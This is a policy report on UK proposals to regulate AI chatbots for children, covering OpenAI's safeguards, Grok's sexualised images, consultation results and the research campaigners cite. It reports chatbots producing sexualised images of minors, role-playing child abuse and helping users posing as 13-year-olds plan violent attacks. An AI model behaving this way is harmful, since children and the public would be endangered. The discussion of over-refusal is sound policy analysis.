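OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* records how the company described them to online-safety specialists from across Europe in April 2026. If the system detects that the teenager is in distress, it alerts the parent by phone call, email or text, unless the parent has opted out. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and the teenager cannot change a setting that the parent has fixed. OpenAI uses conversations to train its models by default, but this can be switched off.

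These controls help only teenagers whose parents have linked an account, and even then they may work badly. In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in almost all the cases the Center simulated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

OpenAI's other main safeguard, age prediction, does not depend on parents. The company began introducing it in January 2026, a few weeks before the plan. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from their language, their activity, the content they ask for and their device settings. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which reduce exposure to graphic violence, dangerous challenges and depictions of self-harm. Adults wrongly given these settings can appeal by proving their age. Most adults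 therefore don't have to prove their age, but OpenAI analyses everyone's use of ChatGPT to identify children.

OpenAI says on its page *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated on 29 July 2026, that it is committed to complying with the Act and takes measures to prevent, detect and remove illegal content. It uses automated classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal images. It aims to review complaints within 10 business days, and people in the UK can use a special form to report that OpenAI is breaking the Act.

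OpenAI does not say on the page whether it regards an ordinary ChatGPT conversation as subject to the Act, the point on which the February plan matters most. It refers to "our services" throughout, but the only one it singles out is ChatGPT Search, where it says it protects users from illegal or harmful search results. OpenAI says it looks for illegal content, but readers cannot tell from the page whether Ofcom could fine it for failing to find any in a private chat.

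For a company that already does much of this, the new duties might change the consequences of failure more than its daily work. They would make a bigger practical difference to a small provider that does none of this now.

### The rules OpenAI wants Europe and Britain to adopt

In May 2026, while the consultation was still open, OpenAI published *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, addressed to the UK as well as the EU. This is the closest OpenAI has come to publicly answering the British proposals, though the document covers children's safety in general and does not comment on the February plan.

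The blueprint has five parts. The first asks governments to encourage AI in education, and the others propose obligations for AI companies:

- They should estimate users' ages by methods that protect privacy, and apply the safer settings when in doubt.
- They should have safety policies for under-18s, test them before release, monitor them afterwards and publish a child safety policy. Their chatbots should not encourage suicide or self-harm, take part in graphic sexual or violent role-play, coach children in restrictive diets or encourage them to keep secrets from trusted adults.
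- They should not manipulate minors. Chatbots should make clear that they are not human, suggest breaks in long sessions and direct children in distress to a helpline.
- They should offer parental controls and, by default, notify a parent with a linked account if a teenager expresses suicidal intent.

OpenAI was asking for these obligations to be made law, and some of them closely resemble Kidron's. Both lists include testing before release, referrals to helplines, a ban on misleading children into thinking a chatbot is human, and action against manipulative design. Both also cover harms that are legal.

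Kidron's and OpenAI's proposals differ mainly over what happens when a company fails to comply. Kidron proposed up to five years in prison and a right for families to go to court. OpenAI proposed no penalty and did not say who should check that companies comply.

OpenAI had been more specific in the United States. At the April meeting, it described a framework it was developing there with Common Sense Media, an American children's organisation. Under that framework, companies would have to submit an annual independent child-safety audit to a state's attorney general. OpenAI said it was considering how to adapt the framework for Europe, but the blueprint that followed in May does not include an audit. Perhaps OpenAI assumed that European regulators would do the checking, as Ofcom might in Britain, but the audit was the part of the framework that would have let outsiders find out whether the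 safeguards worked.

The blueprint also goes further than techUK in the case of the lonely 12-year-old. OpenAI said chatbots should avoid behaviour that may lead children to see them as conscious, as a romantic partner or as a friend, and it did not limit this to companion services. The wording on overreliance is weaker, because it says companies should not build systems that "intentionally" encourage it, and a general chatbot might make a child dependent without the company intending it.

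OpenAI's commercial interest shows most clearly in the part on education. The company wants a "clear legal distinction" between AI tools for learning, productivity and assistance, and other digital services with different risks. It says social media was designed to capture attention, while AI is a tool for building and learning. Most teenagers may well use ChatGPT that way, but the distinction would also help keep ChatGPT out of any restrictions written for social media.

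OpenAI has dealt with criminal content separately. In April, in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), it recommended changes to American law on AI and child sexual exploitation. On 16 November, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, it released a tool for detecting abuse images, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators. Both steps concern the problem that illegal content duties address, but OpenAI presented neither as a response to the British plan.

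### Character.AI, Replika and Grok

Character.AI made the most drastic change of any provider. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for under-18s by 25 November. Megan Garcia had sued the company a year earlier over the death of her son, and other families had since sued too. Kidron described the chatbot as restricted to adults, which was true of open-ended chat, but teenagers could still use other features, such as interactive stories.

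California had also passed a law on chatbots, SB 243, earlier that October, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. The lawsuits, the new law and bad publicity could each have influenced Character.AI, and the dates alone don't show which of them did. The February plan can't have influenced the company, because it came over three months later.

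Replika would be one of the services most affected by techUK's proposal because it is a companion chatbot. In December 2025, CMS thought such apps might fall outside British online safety law. The view of Replika's maker on the plan is unknown.

X's January limits on Grok also came before the plan. PYMNTS reported that they followed a government threat of criminal sanctions. In February, Starmer claimed credit for them, saying "We threatened action, and we won that battle," according to Daily Sabah.

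He may have been partly right, but X was also under pressure elsewhere. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* notes that California's justice department was investigating too. Simmons & Simmons wrote in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* that X's explanation to Ofcom had not satisfied the regulator. Outsiders cannot check why, because Ofcom declined a freedom of information request for the explanation.

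The scandal does not seem to have driven users away from Grok. City AM cited figures from the analytics company Apptopia showing that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, the month of the scandal. This is weak evidence, because it covers one month in one country and Grok might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but it does not support the idea that losing users would have forced xAI to act.

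| Date | Step | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raine family had sued in August |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits by bereaved families, and a new California law |
| 15 January 2026 | X announces limits on Grok | Ofcom investigation and government threats |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins introducing age prediction | It had announced the idea in September |
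| 15 February 2026 | *The government publishes the February plan* | |
| April 2026 | OpenAI recommends changes to US law on child sexual exploitation | British bills in their final stages |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its European blueprint | UK consultation open until 26 May |
| 29 July 2026 | OpenAI updates its UK Online Safety Act page | Ministers had announced their first decisions in June |
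| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI releases a tool for detecting abuse images | Oregon sued OpenAI in the same month |

The Oregon lawsuit accuses OpenAI of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, Newsroom America reported. Oregon and Virginia also sued over sexualised images of children made by Grok, ten months after X said it had dealt with the problem. The Grok lawsuits may concern images made before the limits took effect, so they don't prove that the limits failed.

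### The case against age checks and bans

The fullest published argument against treating chatbots like social media comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, some of which make chatbots. Its August paper, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), criticises the nearly 100 bills on chatbots in American states. ITIF also responded to the British consultation, but the August paper is about American law.

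Ambrose says that child suicides, violent shootings and the radicalisation of young people have established a clear need for regulation, but objects to copying policies from social media. Ambrose argues that age checks for everyone and outright bans failed to deal with the risks of social media and cut children off from its benefits, and that they would do the same with chatbots while inconveniencing adults. Ambrose also advises against restricting content, regulating time limits and blaming sycophancy, and thinks talk of "addiction" misleads lawmakers.

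Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead of age checks. A parent setting up a phone or computer could mark the user as a child, and the device would pass this on to apps and websites. Any service with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Adults would not have to show their face or passport, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal data. For other risks, such as a child's emotional attachment to a chatbot, Ambrose would start with parental controls.

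The proposal answers Open Rights Group's main objection better than techUK's or OpenAI's does. OpenAI's age prediction examines every user, while the flag affects only those whose parents turn it on. Relying on parents is also a weakness, because the flag protects the lonely 12-year-old only if an adult at home knows about the setting and uses it, and the children at greatest risk may be the least likely to have such an adult. A child can also borrow someone else's phone.

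The Children's Coalition for Online Safety had already rejected leaving so much to families. In May, its *Statement on the UK Government's Growing up in the online world consultation* (2026) said that real protection meant dealing with systemic risks, "not leaving parents and children to protect themselves". Ministers took the same view when they opened the consultation, and said industry, not parents, was responsible for making online services safe for children by default (Parallel Parliament, *"Growing up in the Online World" Consultation*, 2026).

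Ambrose also recommends encouraging industry to regulate itself through best practices. Critics reply that a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. None of the steps in the table is known to have been reversed, but companies do change what they let chatbots do. In October 2025, a month after promising stricter protection for teenagers, OpenAI said that from December it would let verified adults use ChatGPT to create erotica. NYU Stern's centre contrasted the plan with ChatGPT's loftier original goals. The plan removed no protections for children, but it made the accuracy of OpenAI's age checks much more important.

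techUK's own paper gives the critics some support, since it acknowledges that individual platforms have cut their spending on trust and safety. It wanted regulators to act against those platforms and leave the others alone. For that, a regulator needs a legal duty to enforce, and the illegal content duties would supply only some of what is missing. A company could meet all of them and still drop its parental controls or reopen romantic role-play to 15-year-olds, unless ministers had used the child access power to stop it.

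## Answers to the government's consultation on children and chatbots

Ministers had promised to consult the public before using the child access power. Their consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026, and the technology department, DSIT, counted 116,211 responses.

The questions on chatbots were only about children. DSIT did not ask whether chatbot companies should have duties on illegal content, because the government had already decided that they should. According to CMS's *The "world's most ambitious" consultation on social media?* (2026), the questions were essentially about whether children should be able to use chatbots without restriction. The government was worried that many children were asking AI for advice, some because they felt they had no one else to talk to, and that children were especially likely to treat a chatbot as a friend or even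 a partner.

Anyone who replied after late April, when the Education Secretary promised restrictions on under-16s, could influence the form of those restrictions but probably not whether the government introduced them.

### Where the 116,211 responses came from

| Route | Responses | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | 24,534 | Anyone who wished to, including organisations |
| Open survey for parents | 39,116 | Parents and carers who chose to respond |
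| Open survey for young people | 5,113 | People aged 10 to 21 who chose to respond |
| Panel survey of parents | 5,011 | A representative sample |
| Panel survey of young people | 9,017 | A representative sample aged 10 to 21 |
| Campaign emails | 33,141 | People who sent a template |
| Individual emails | 279 | Often charities, companies and other organisations |

The total is higher than the number of people who responded on their own initiative, because it includes about 14,000 people whom the polling company Savanta recruited and questioned for the government. Some people may also have responded by more than one route, and DSIT did not remove duplicates.

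More than a quarter of the responses were copies of the same email. DSIT printed the text but did not name the organiser. The senders thanked ministers for promising restrictions and asked them to "raise the age for harmful social media features to 16". They mentioned AI only once, asking ministers to cover features that might manipulate children or make them attached to an AI, and did not ask for a minimum age for chatbots.

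The senders cited *A Joint Statement of Principles for Furthering the Protection of Children Online*, which children's organisations and bereaved parents had published in April. The senders' list of harmful features closely follows the statement. The organiser was probably a signatory or an ally of one, though we cannot confirm this from the text alone.

Respondents to the full questionnaire were also an unusual group. Of those who gave their occupation, 68% said they worked with children or young people in an education setting. DSIT warned that poorer families were underrepresented, but did not include the number of education workers in its list of caveats.

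A person could complete the full questionnaire more than once. DSIT looked for organised cheating and found none. It reported that 93% of responses came from a unique internet address, and that the most from any one address was 18. The largest clusters came from schools.

### How an AI tool sorted the written answers

Officials analysed the written answers with Consult, an AI tool that the government built for this purpose. Reading the answers to a large consultation used to take civil servants months. Consult proposed common themes from the answers to each question. Officials checked these themes against the answers, corrected the inaccurate ones and discarded irrelevant or repetitive ones. Consult then counted how many answers mentioned each remaining theme.

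DSIT changed the usual process by running the tool halfway through the consultation, on about 12,000 responses, and using the themes it found to guide the final analysis. This risked leaving arguments that people made only in May without a theme. As a safeguard, the tool flagged later responses and those with a lot of evidence, and officials read the ones that fitted no existing theme. They also checked that the early responses resembled the full set. But DSIT's summary gives no figure for how often the tool put an answer under the wrong theme, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the counts are.

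DSIT reported the counts in words. "Very few" means up to 5% of responses, "few" means 6% to 10%, "a small number" 11% to 25%, "some" 26% to 45%, and "around half" 46% to 55%. Two themes that both had "some" support could therefore differ by up to 19 percentage points.

The counts are also a poor measure of support because, as DSIT acknowledged, they include only people who thought to write something down. Question 28 asked which chatbot functions should have a minimum age, and "few" respondents named sexual or romantic content. But in question 27, where respondents could tick a box, 80% picked the ability to produce such content as one of the riskiest features. Around half of the answers to question 28 said that all chatbots should have age restrictions, which would cover sexual content without naming it.

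### What respondents thought of chatbots

Question 26 was about the benefits of chatbots for children. Some respondents mentioned learning, including help with homework, explanations of difficult topics and support for children with additional needs. Some saw little or no benefit. Very few mentioned emotional support.

In question 27, respondents chose the riskiest features from a list and could tick as many as they liked.

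| Feature | All respondents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading answers | 82% | 85% |
| Imitating a romantic relationship | 82% | 86% |
| Imitating a friendship | 80% | 86% |
| Mature content, such as sexual role-play | 80% | 87% |
| Realistic interactions | 74% | 81% |
| Flattering language | 72% | 77% |
| Imitating empathy | 70% | 74% |
| Personalised interactions | 69% | 74% |
| The type of content generated (video, text, audio or images) | 63% | 68% |
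| Allowing children to have accounts | 62% | 71% |
| Encouraging further questions | 59% | 65% |
| Remembering earlier conversations | 54% | 59% |

More than half of respondents ticked each of the twelve features, and the top four are only about two percentage points apart. The table is therefore better evidence of general unease than of which features concerned respondents most.

Most of these features are legal, so ministers would have to deal with them through the child access power and not the illegal content duties.

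### The vote for age restrictions

In question 29, DSIT asked whether AI chatbots should have minimum age restrictions. Respondents could choose a minimum age, limits on certain features, or both. DSIT published separate figures for parents, and subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for everyone else.

| Answer | All | Parents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 7,393 | 3,908 | 3,485 |
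| Limits on certain features | 2,357 | 1,154 | 1,203 |
| Both | 6,332 | 3,234 | 3,098 |
| **Any of these restrictions** | **16,082 (77%)** | **8,296 (90%)** | **7,786 (67%)** |
| No restrictions | 3,947 (19%) | 775 (8%) | 3,172 (27%) |
| Don't know or prefer not to answer | 903 (4%) | 190 (2%) | 713 (6%) |
| Total | 20,932 | 9,261 | 11,671 |

"Everyone else" includes people who did not say whether they were parents.

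The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. People with strong views are more likely to spend time on a long government questionnaire. The overall figure also depends on the share of respondents who were parents, which was 44% for this question. If it had been 25%, and each group's answers had stayed the same, the total would have been about 72% instead of 77%.

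Respondents also did not have to say what the minimum age should be, so a person who wanted to keep eight-year-olds off companion chatbots counted the same as one who wanted to keep 17-year-olds off ChatGPT. The 77% includes people who wanted only to restrict certain features; 66% wanted a minimum age.

DSIT said that only the panel surveys could support conclusions about the whole country. But when it announced its first decisions in June, it said that nine in ten parents backed a social media ban for under-16s, a figure from the open survey (91%). In the representative survey, 76% of parents agreed with a minimum age of 16.

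### Age checks for adults

A minimum age for chatbots would probably mean more age checks. DSIT asked in question 31 whether adults should complete these checks more often "if it means children are safer online". In its email to DSIT, one organisation objected to the question's assumption that more checks would make children safer.

Even with this wording, the answers were more divided than those on chatbots. Overall, 63% agreed and 33% disagreed, nearly all of them strongly. Parents agreed by 84% to 12%. Among everyone else, 46% agreed and 48% disagreed. Open Rights Group's objections to age checks therefore had considerable support among non-parents, though these respondents were no more representative than the others.

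Outside the group of parents, 7,786 people wanted restrictions on chatbots, but only 5,769 agreed that adults should complete more age checks, so at least 2,000 supported restrictions without agreeing to the checks. These views may be consistent, since some may have wanted parents to enforce the limits, or wanted chatbots to drop certain features for everyone. But a government that imposes a minimum age should expect some supporters of restrictions to object when they have to prove their own age.

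In the free-text answers to question 30, on the likely effects of restricting chatbots, some respondents predicted that children would be safer. This was the most common prediction. A few expected children to get round the rules, a few thought children would lose educational help, and a small number worried about privacy and surveillance.

### What the representative surveys found

The best evidence of what parents think comes from the panel surveys. Savanta set quotas for characteristics such as region, ethnicity and social class, then weighted the results to match the UK population, according to its *Children's Wellbeing Online*. It also ran open surveys with the same questions on a government website, so readers can see how much self-selection changed the answers. Among young people, only those aged 16 to 21 answered the questions about chatbots.

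| Group | Support a minimum age for chatbots | Support limits on chatbot features |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, representative panel | 84% | 85% |
| Parents, open survey | 94% | 95% |
| Ages 16–21, representative panel | 83% | 90% |
| Ages 16–21, open survey | 66% | 74% |

The open surveys overstated how much parents and young people disagreed about chatbots, because self-selection pushed the two groups' results in opposite directions. Parents were 28 percentage points more likely than young people to want a minimum age in the open surveys, but the difference was one point in the representative surveys.

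Savanta also asked parents in the panels to rank the three riskiest features, which gives a clearer idea of their priorities. Romantic relationships came first, in the top three for 46% of parents, followed by chatbots that seem to have real thoughts or feelings (36%) and those that offer friendship (34%). Only 16% included confident but wrong answers, although false answers had narrowly topped the list in the full questionnaire. Most parents apparently see a chatbot's mistakes as a risk, but worry more about their child becoming emotionally attached to it.

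In both the representative and the open survey, 81% of parents agreed with age checks for adults. Savanta instead asked young people whether age checks by online companies would help to keep them safer, and 66% said yes in the representative survey, compared with 27% in the open survey. In the open survey, 78% of young people expected that children would have to share private information such as identity documents, compared with 38% in the representative survey.

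These surveys have gaps too. Savanta did not survey adults in general, so no part of the consultation shows what the public as a whole thinks about chatbots. The 16-to-21 age range consists mostly of adults, who could support a minimum age knowing it would never apply to them. It is also easier to agree with restrictions in general than with a particular one. Although 85% of parents wanted limits on certain features, no more than 48% chose any single item from Savanta's list of things to restrict.

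### What children said

The restrictions would affect under-16s most, but Savanta did not ask them about chatbots in its surveys. The main record of their views comes from seven "Hack" events around the UK, where more than 200 people aged 10 to 18 discussed life online and designed their own proposals. Savanta describes the events in a summary for young people, *Children's wellbeing online* (2026).

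The participants often raised AI unprompted, at some events more often than social media. Many used chatbots for homework and revision, or to ask things they were too embarrassed to ask in class. They worried most about misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Their second major concern was chatbots that act as romantic partners or close friends. They also thought relying on AI for schoolwork might stop them thinking for themselves.

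They most consistently asked for a law requiring clear labels on AI-generated content. They also wanted schools to teach pupils how to recognise it. These priorities differed from the government's, since DSIT's chatbot questions were mainly about age limits and risky features. A minimum age for chatbots would not stop a 14-year-old from seeing a fake video on someone else's phone.

Another group of young people told MPs and peers that a chatbot can feel safer than the open internet, because it answers them directly and they don't come across harmful material while searching. They also said it helps those who lack the confidence to ask a teacher or parent. The Internet Watch Foundation, which ran the session for a parliamentary group, reported these comments in its answer to the consultation, IWF (2026).

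Older teenagers and young adults were also more likely than parents to value a chatbot's company. In the panel surveys, 22% of those aged 16 to 21 saw a benefit in having someone to talk to when friends or adults are not around, while 6% of parents ranked this among their top three benefits. The two groups may have answered in slightly different formats, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, removing companion features would take away something that a minority of young people value.

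Over 2,200 teachers and youth workers answered a separate survey. They said they regularly saw children treat AI as if it were real or human, and 85% supported a minimum age for chatbots.

### Where industry and civil society agreed

Officials read the 279 individual emails without using Consult, and their summary does not name the senders. According to DSIT, both companies and civil-society organisations thought chatbots had significant benefits for children but worried about features that imitate empathy, friendship or romance.

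They also agreed on much of the remedy. Both wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk features, such as simulated emotions, memory of earlier conversations, sexual or romantic role-play, and anything designed to prolong a conversation. Both supported clear reminders that the user is talking to an AI. They wanted chatbots to be limited in what they tell children about subjects such as suicide and self-harm, and to direct children to suitable services when those subjects come up.

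Those last two ideas need careful drafting to work together. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all may leave a frightened teenager with just a phone number, while one that withholds information about methods can still ask whether she is safe and encourage her to ring Samaritans.

The summary does not show which companies accepted these limits. Respondents included the makers of Fortnite and Duolingo as well as chatbot developers, and a games company has little to lose by agreeing that romantic role-play is risky. The summary also includes claims from single respondents that readers cannot check. One organisation said that half of the 59 companion chatbot platforms it tested showed sexualised content on their first page without an age check, but DSIT does not name the organisation or describe the test.

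### Where they disagreed

Industry and civil society disagreed over which services the rules should cover. Companies wanted the rules "tightly targeted" at higher-risk chatbots, and warned that a broad definition would discourage people from developing and testing new products. Games companies feared that the rules might cover ordinary communication between players. techUK had already publicly taken a similar position. Other respondents pointed out that chatbots inside popular messaging apps bring new risks to services that children already use, which is a good reason not to exempt every embedded chatbot.

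DSIT recorded support for minimum ages only from respondents outside industry, and they disagreed on the age. Some wanted to keep under-13s off companion chatbots, such as Replika, and similar high-risk services, with protections for older children. Others wanted to bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots, and some wanted to ban under-16s from all chatbots, including ChatGPT.

Respondents also differed over how the Online Safety Act should apply to chatbots. Civil-society organisations wanted the Act to cover them fully, so that every provider would have to assess and reduce its risks. Industry preferred what it called a risk-based framework, which it said would give businesses certainty and still protect children as the technology changed. The two positions may be more similar than they appear, since the Act is already based on risk assessment. The main dispute is whether a company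 that considers its chatbot low-risk should have to prove it with an assessment.

A few respondents went further. One wanted independent safety tests before any AI model is released, and another wanted a single regulator for AI across all sectors.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's answer

The IWF supported both a minimum age for chatbots and limits on their features, but it worried that the government was treating age limits as the main solution. It pointed out that the risk does not end at 16, since 14- to 17-year-olds are the most frequent users of its service for removing nude images of themselves.

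The IWF had found companion chatbots that role-played as children and encouraged users to act out sexual abuse. This was among the functions it wanted restricted by age, because it feared that such chatbots would make harmful sexual behaviour seem normal and give children an outlet for sexual thoughts about younger children. However, an age check would not stop adults from using these chatbots, so a minimum age cannot replace the illegal content duties.

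In two months of 2025, IWF also confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on one website that offered chatbot characters. Most of the images showed girls aged 11 to 13, and 94% were in Category C, the least severe of the three legal categories. The law does not allow IWF to test whether the chatbots would produce such images on request, so it could not find out whether the chatbots had made the images on the site.

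The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) cited a journalist's 2024 test in which a Character.AI chatbot flirted with a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl. Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s, so the test is better evidence of what companion chatbots can do than of what the company now offers children. IWF also credited OpenAI for banning the sexualisation of minors and for its proposals on preventing AI-enabled abuse.

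IWF and other organisations that work against child sexual abuse asked ministers to use the illegal AI content power to bring chatbots into the Online Safety Act. They also wanted further laws to require risk assessments, thorough product testing and penalties for companies that fail to manage their risks. Chatbots would have to refer anyone who asked about abuse images to a service such as Stop It Now, a helpline for people worried about their own or someone else's behaviour. Kidron had proposed similar testing and referrals in March, but she relied on new criminal offences, whereas these organisations wanted the requirements in the Online Safety Act.

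They also asked for action against chatbots that "simulate" the offence of sexual communication with a child. The word "simulate" matters because a chatbot is not a person and may be unable to commit the offence itself. Without a specific rule, a company could argue that a sexual conversation between its chatbot and a 12-year-old was harmful but not illegal.

### The NSPCC, 5Rights and other groups

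DSIT's list of respondents also includes the NSPCC, 5Rights, the Molly Rose Foundation and Internet Matters. In its submission, Internet Matters (2026) said that parents and children accept that they have a role in online safety but say they cannot manage it alone. This counts against proposals that rely mainly on parental controls.

When the consultation opened, Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation told ministers to follow the evidence and avoid "simplistic solutions" that would soon unravel, LBC reported. He also repeated his call for a new Online Safety Act.

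The NSPCC, 5Rights, IWF, Internet Matters and SWGfL had set out what they wanted in April, when they signed the joint statement that the campaign emails cited. Lord Nash signed it too, although he had led the campaign in the Lords for a social media ban that several of these charities opposed. The signatories avoided that argument by agreeing that nobody should talk about "banning" children. They said a company should instead have to earn the right to have children as users.

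*A Joint Statement of Principles for Furthering the Protection of Children Online* would require companies to prove that their services met minimum standards of safe design and to open their data to independent researchers. Companies that could not do so would have to keep children out or face penalties like those in the Online Safety Act, but children and parents would not be penalised. The signatories wanted this to cover companion chatbots and chatbot features inside other services, which would rule out techUK's exemption for embedded AI.

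Unlike a fixed age limit, the plan would reward safer design, because a company could keep its teenage customers if it removed romantic role-play and pleas to keep talking. But the signatories did not say how much attachment is too much. They wanted the standards to address AI features "raising risks of attachment or manipulation", and almost any chatbot that is friendly and remembers a child's name might raise some risk of attachment. Someone would have to decide how to distinguish a helpful tutor from a companion, a problem that techUK and Kidron had tried to solve with their own definitions.

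## Tests and surveys that the groups rely on

The consultation recorded what people wanted the government to do about chatbots. Campaigners and companies also cited research on the products and the children who use them, but some of their claims went beyond what the research showed. Researchers who pose as children can show that a chatbot can give dangerous answers, but not how many real children have received them. A survey can be used to estimate how many children confide in chatbots, but a single survey cannot show whether the lonely ones were lonely before they started. To test whether a law works, researchers need measurements from before and after it, and preferably a comparison with children it did not protect.

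### The estimate of 23,338 images

On 22 January 2026, about three weeks before the February plan, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. CCDH based its estimates on a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, or 0.5%, and CCDH applied that proportion to the total to reach 23,338. The Decoder reproduced the results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

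The last three digits of the estimate are therefore not meaningful. Even if CCDH drew its sample at random and sorted every image correctly, the true total could still be between about 19,000 and 28,000 because of sampling error.

Sorting errors could matter more than chance because the category is so small. If the reviewers had mistaken one in every 400 of the other images for a sexualised image of a child, about 50 of the 101 would be wrong, and the estimate would be about twice what it should be. They could also have missed some sexualised images of children. It is unclear who sorted the images. The table describes an "AI-assisted analysis", while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both descriptions could be true if staff checked the images that software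 had picked out.

CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, counting people in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The test in UK criminal law is whether an image is indecent, and a picture of a girl in a bikini could be among the 101 without meeting it. The estimate is therefore not a count of illegal images.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, analysed over 20,000 Grok images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. According to AI Forensics' *Flash Report*, researchers then checked those images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, some of them very young. That is about 0.15% of all the images analysed, and the same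 proportion of CCDH's total would be roughly 7,000. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different days and used different definitions, so neither disproves the other. Together they suggest that Grok made thousands of sexualised images of children, and possibly tens of thousands.

Estimates of all sexualised images vary for similar reasons. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates 1.8 million over nine days, or 41% of Grok's posts, but counts only images of women. CCDH's figure of 65% includes men and children and covers 11 days.

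Whichever estimate is most accurate, these images appeared on X, which already had duties under the Act. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 29 images, were still on X on 15 January. This is a reason to enforce the existing duties, but it isn't evidence about private chatbots. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app was still undressing real people after X restricted the feature. That is more relevant to private chatbots, but nobody has estimated how many images the app produced.

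### Chatbots that helped to plan violence

CCDH published the test that Baroness Kidron cited in the Lords in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how, in November and December 2025, researchers from CCDH and CNN opened accounts in the names of 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten popular chatbots. Their questions included clues to the user's motive so that a well-designed chatbot could recognise a suspicious request.

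Eight of the ten chatbots were counted as helping, meaning that each gave help in more than half of its responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A chatbot that helped 51% of the time would have counted the same as Perplexity, which helped every time, or Meta AI, which helped in 97% of responses. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped. Claude was the only one that consistently tried to dissuade the user, which it did in 76% of responses.

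This is good evidence that many chatbots had weak safeguards at the end of 2025. It does not show how often teenagers ask such questions, or whether the answers gave a would-be attacker anything they could not have found with a search engine. The result may also have become outdated quickly. Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation, counted at least seven updates to ChatGPT during a research project of about four months in 2025.

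Slides about the test, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), make the much stronger claim that "these plans often translate to real-world violence". Their only example is a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier over activity linked to potential violence but had not told the police. The case raises a serious question about when a company should report a user. But one case does not show that this happens often, and the slides do not show that ChatGPT helped the attacker.

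The slides also present Claude's performance as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. That is a fair conclusion, but the test did not check whether chatbots also refuse harmless questions. A chatbot that refused every question about weapons or terrorism, however innocent, would have got a perfect score. To answer the civil-liberties objection to over-cautious chatbots, CCDH would have needed to ask harmless questions on the same subjects and count the refusals.

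### The 59 companion platforms

There is much less evidence for one organisation's claim in the consultation that half of 59 companion platforms opened with sexualised content and no age check. DSIT says it sometimes included a point made by a single respondent to make sure policymakers considered it. The claim's inclusion in an official summary therefore does not mean that officials had checked it.

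The claim is plausible, since anyone can check a website's first page. But its importance depends on which platforms the organisation chose, because a site with a few hundred users counts as much towards "half of 59" as one with millions. According to Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025), 8% of children had used Character.AI and 2% Replika in spring 2025, while 43% had used ChatGPT. A child who looks for a companion chatbot may well see sexual content straight away, but most children who use chatbots use other kinds.

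The organisation's meaning of "sexualised" is also unclear. If the content was pornographic, the Act already required age checks, and the finding would suggest poor enforcement. If it was something milder, such as a cartoon woman in a low-cut dress, the rule on pornography would not apply, and ministers would probably need the child access power.

### How many children use chatbots for company

Surveys of children's chatbot use produce different results mostly because their questions differ. Estimates of how many children use chatbots range from 56% to 81%, and figures for companionship or friendship range from 9% to 35%.

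| Survey | Who counted as a user | Share of children | What users said | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026 | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% | 9% used one for company or someone to talk to | About 7% |
| Ofcom, May 2026 | Had used AI for at least one activity | 56% | 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | About 6% |
| Internet Matters, July 2025 | Had ever used one of several named chatbots | 64% | 12% used one because they had no one else to speak to | About 8% |
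| Internet Matters, July 2025 | As above | 64% | 35% said it felt like talking to a friend | About 22% |

The last column is the product of the two percentages, because the companionship figures cover only children who already use chatbots. Three different questions about using a chatbot for company each give a figure between 6% and 8% of children. The much higher figure comes from a question about how the conversation *feels*. A boy who uses ChatGPT only for maths homework might say it feels like talking to a friend because it is cheerful and calls him by his name.

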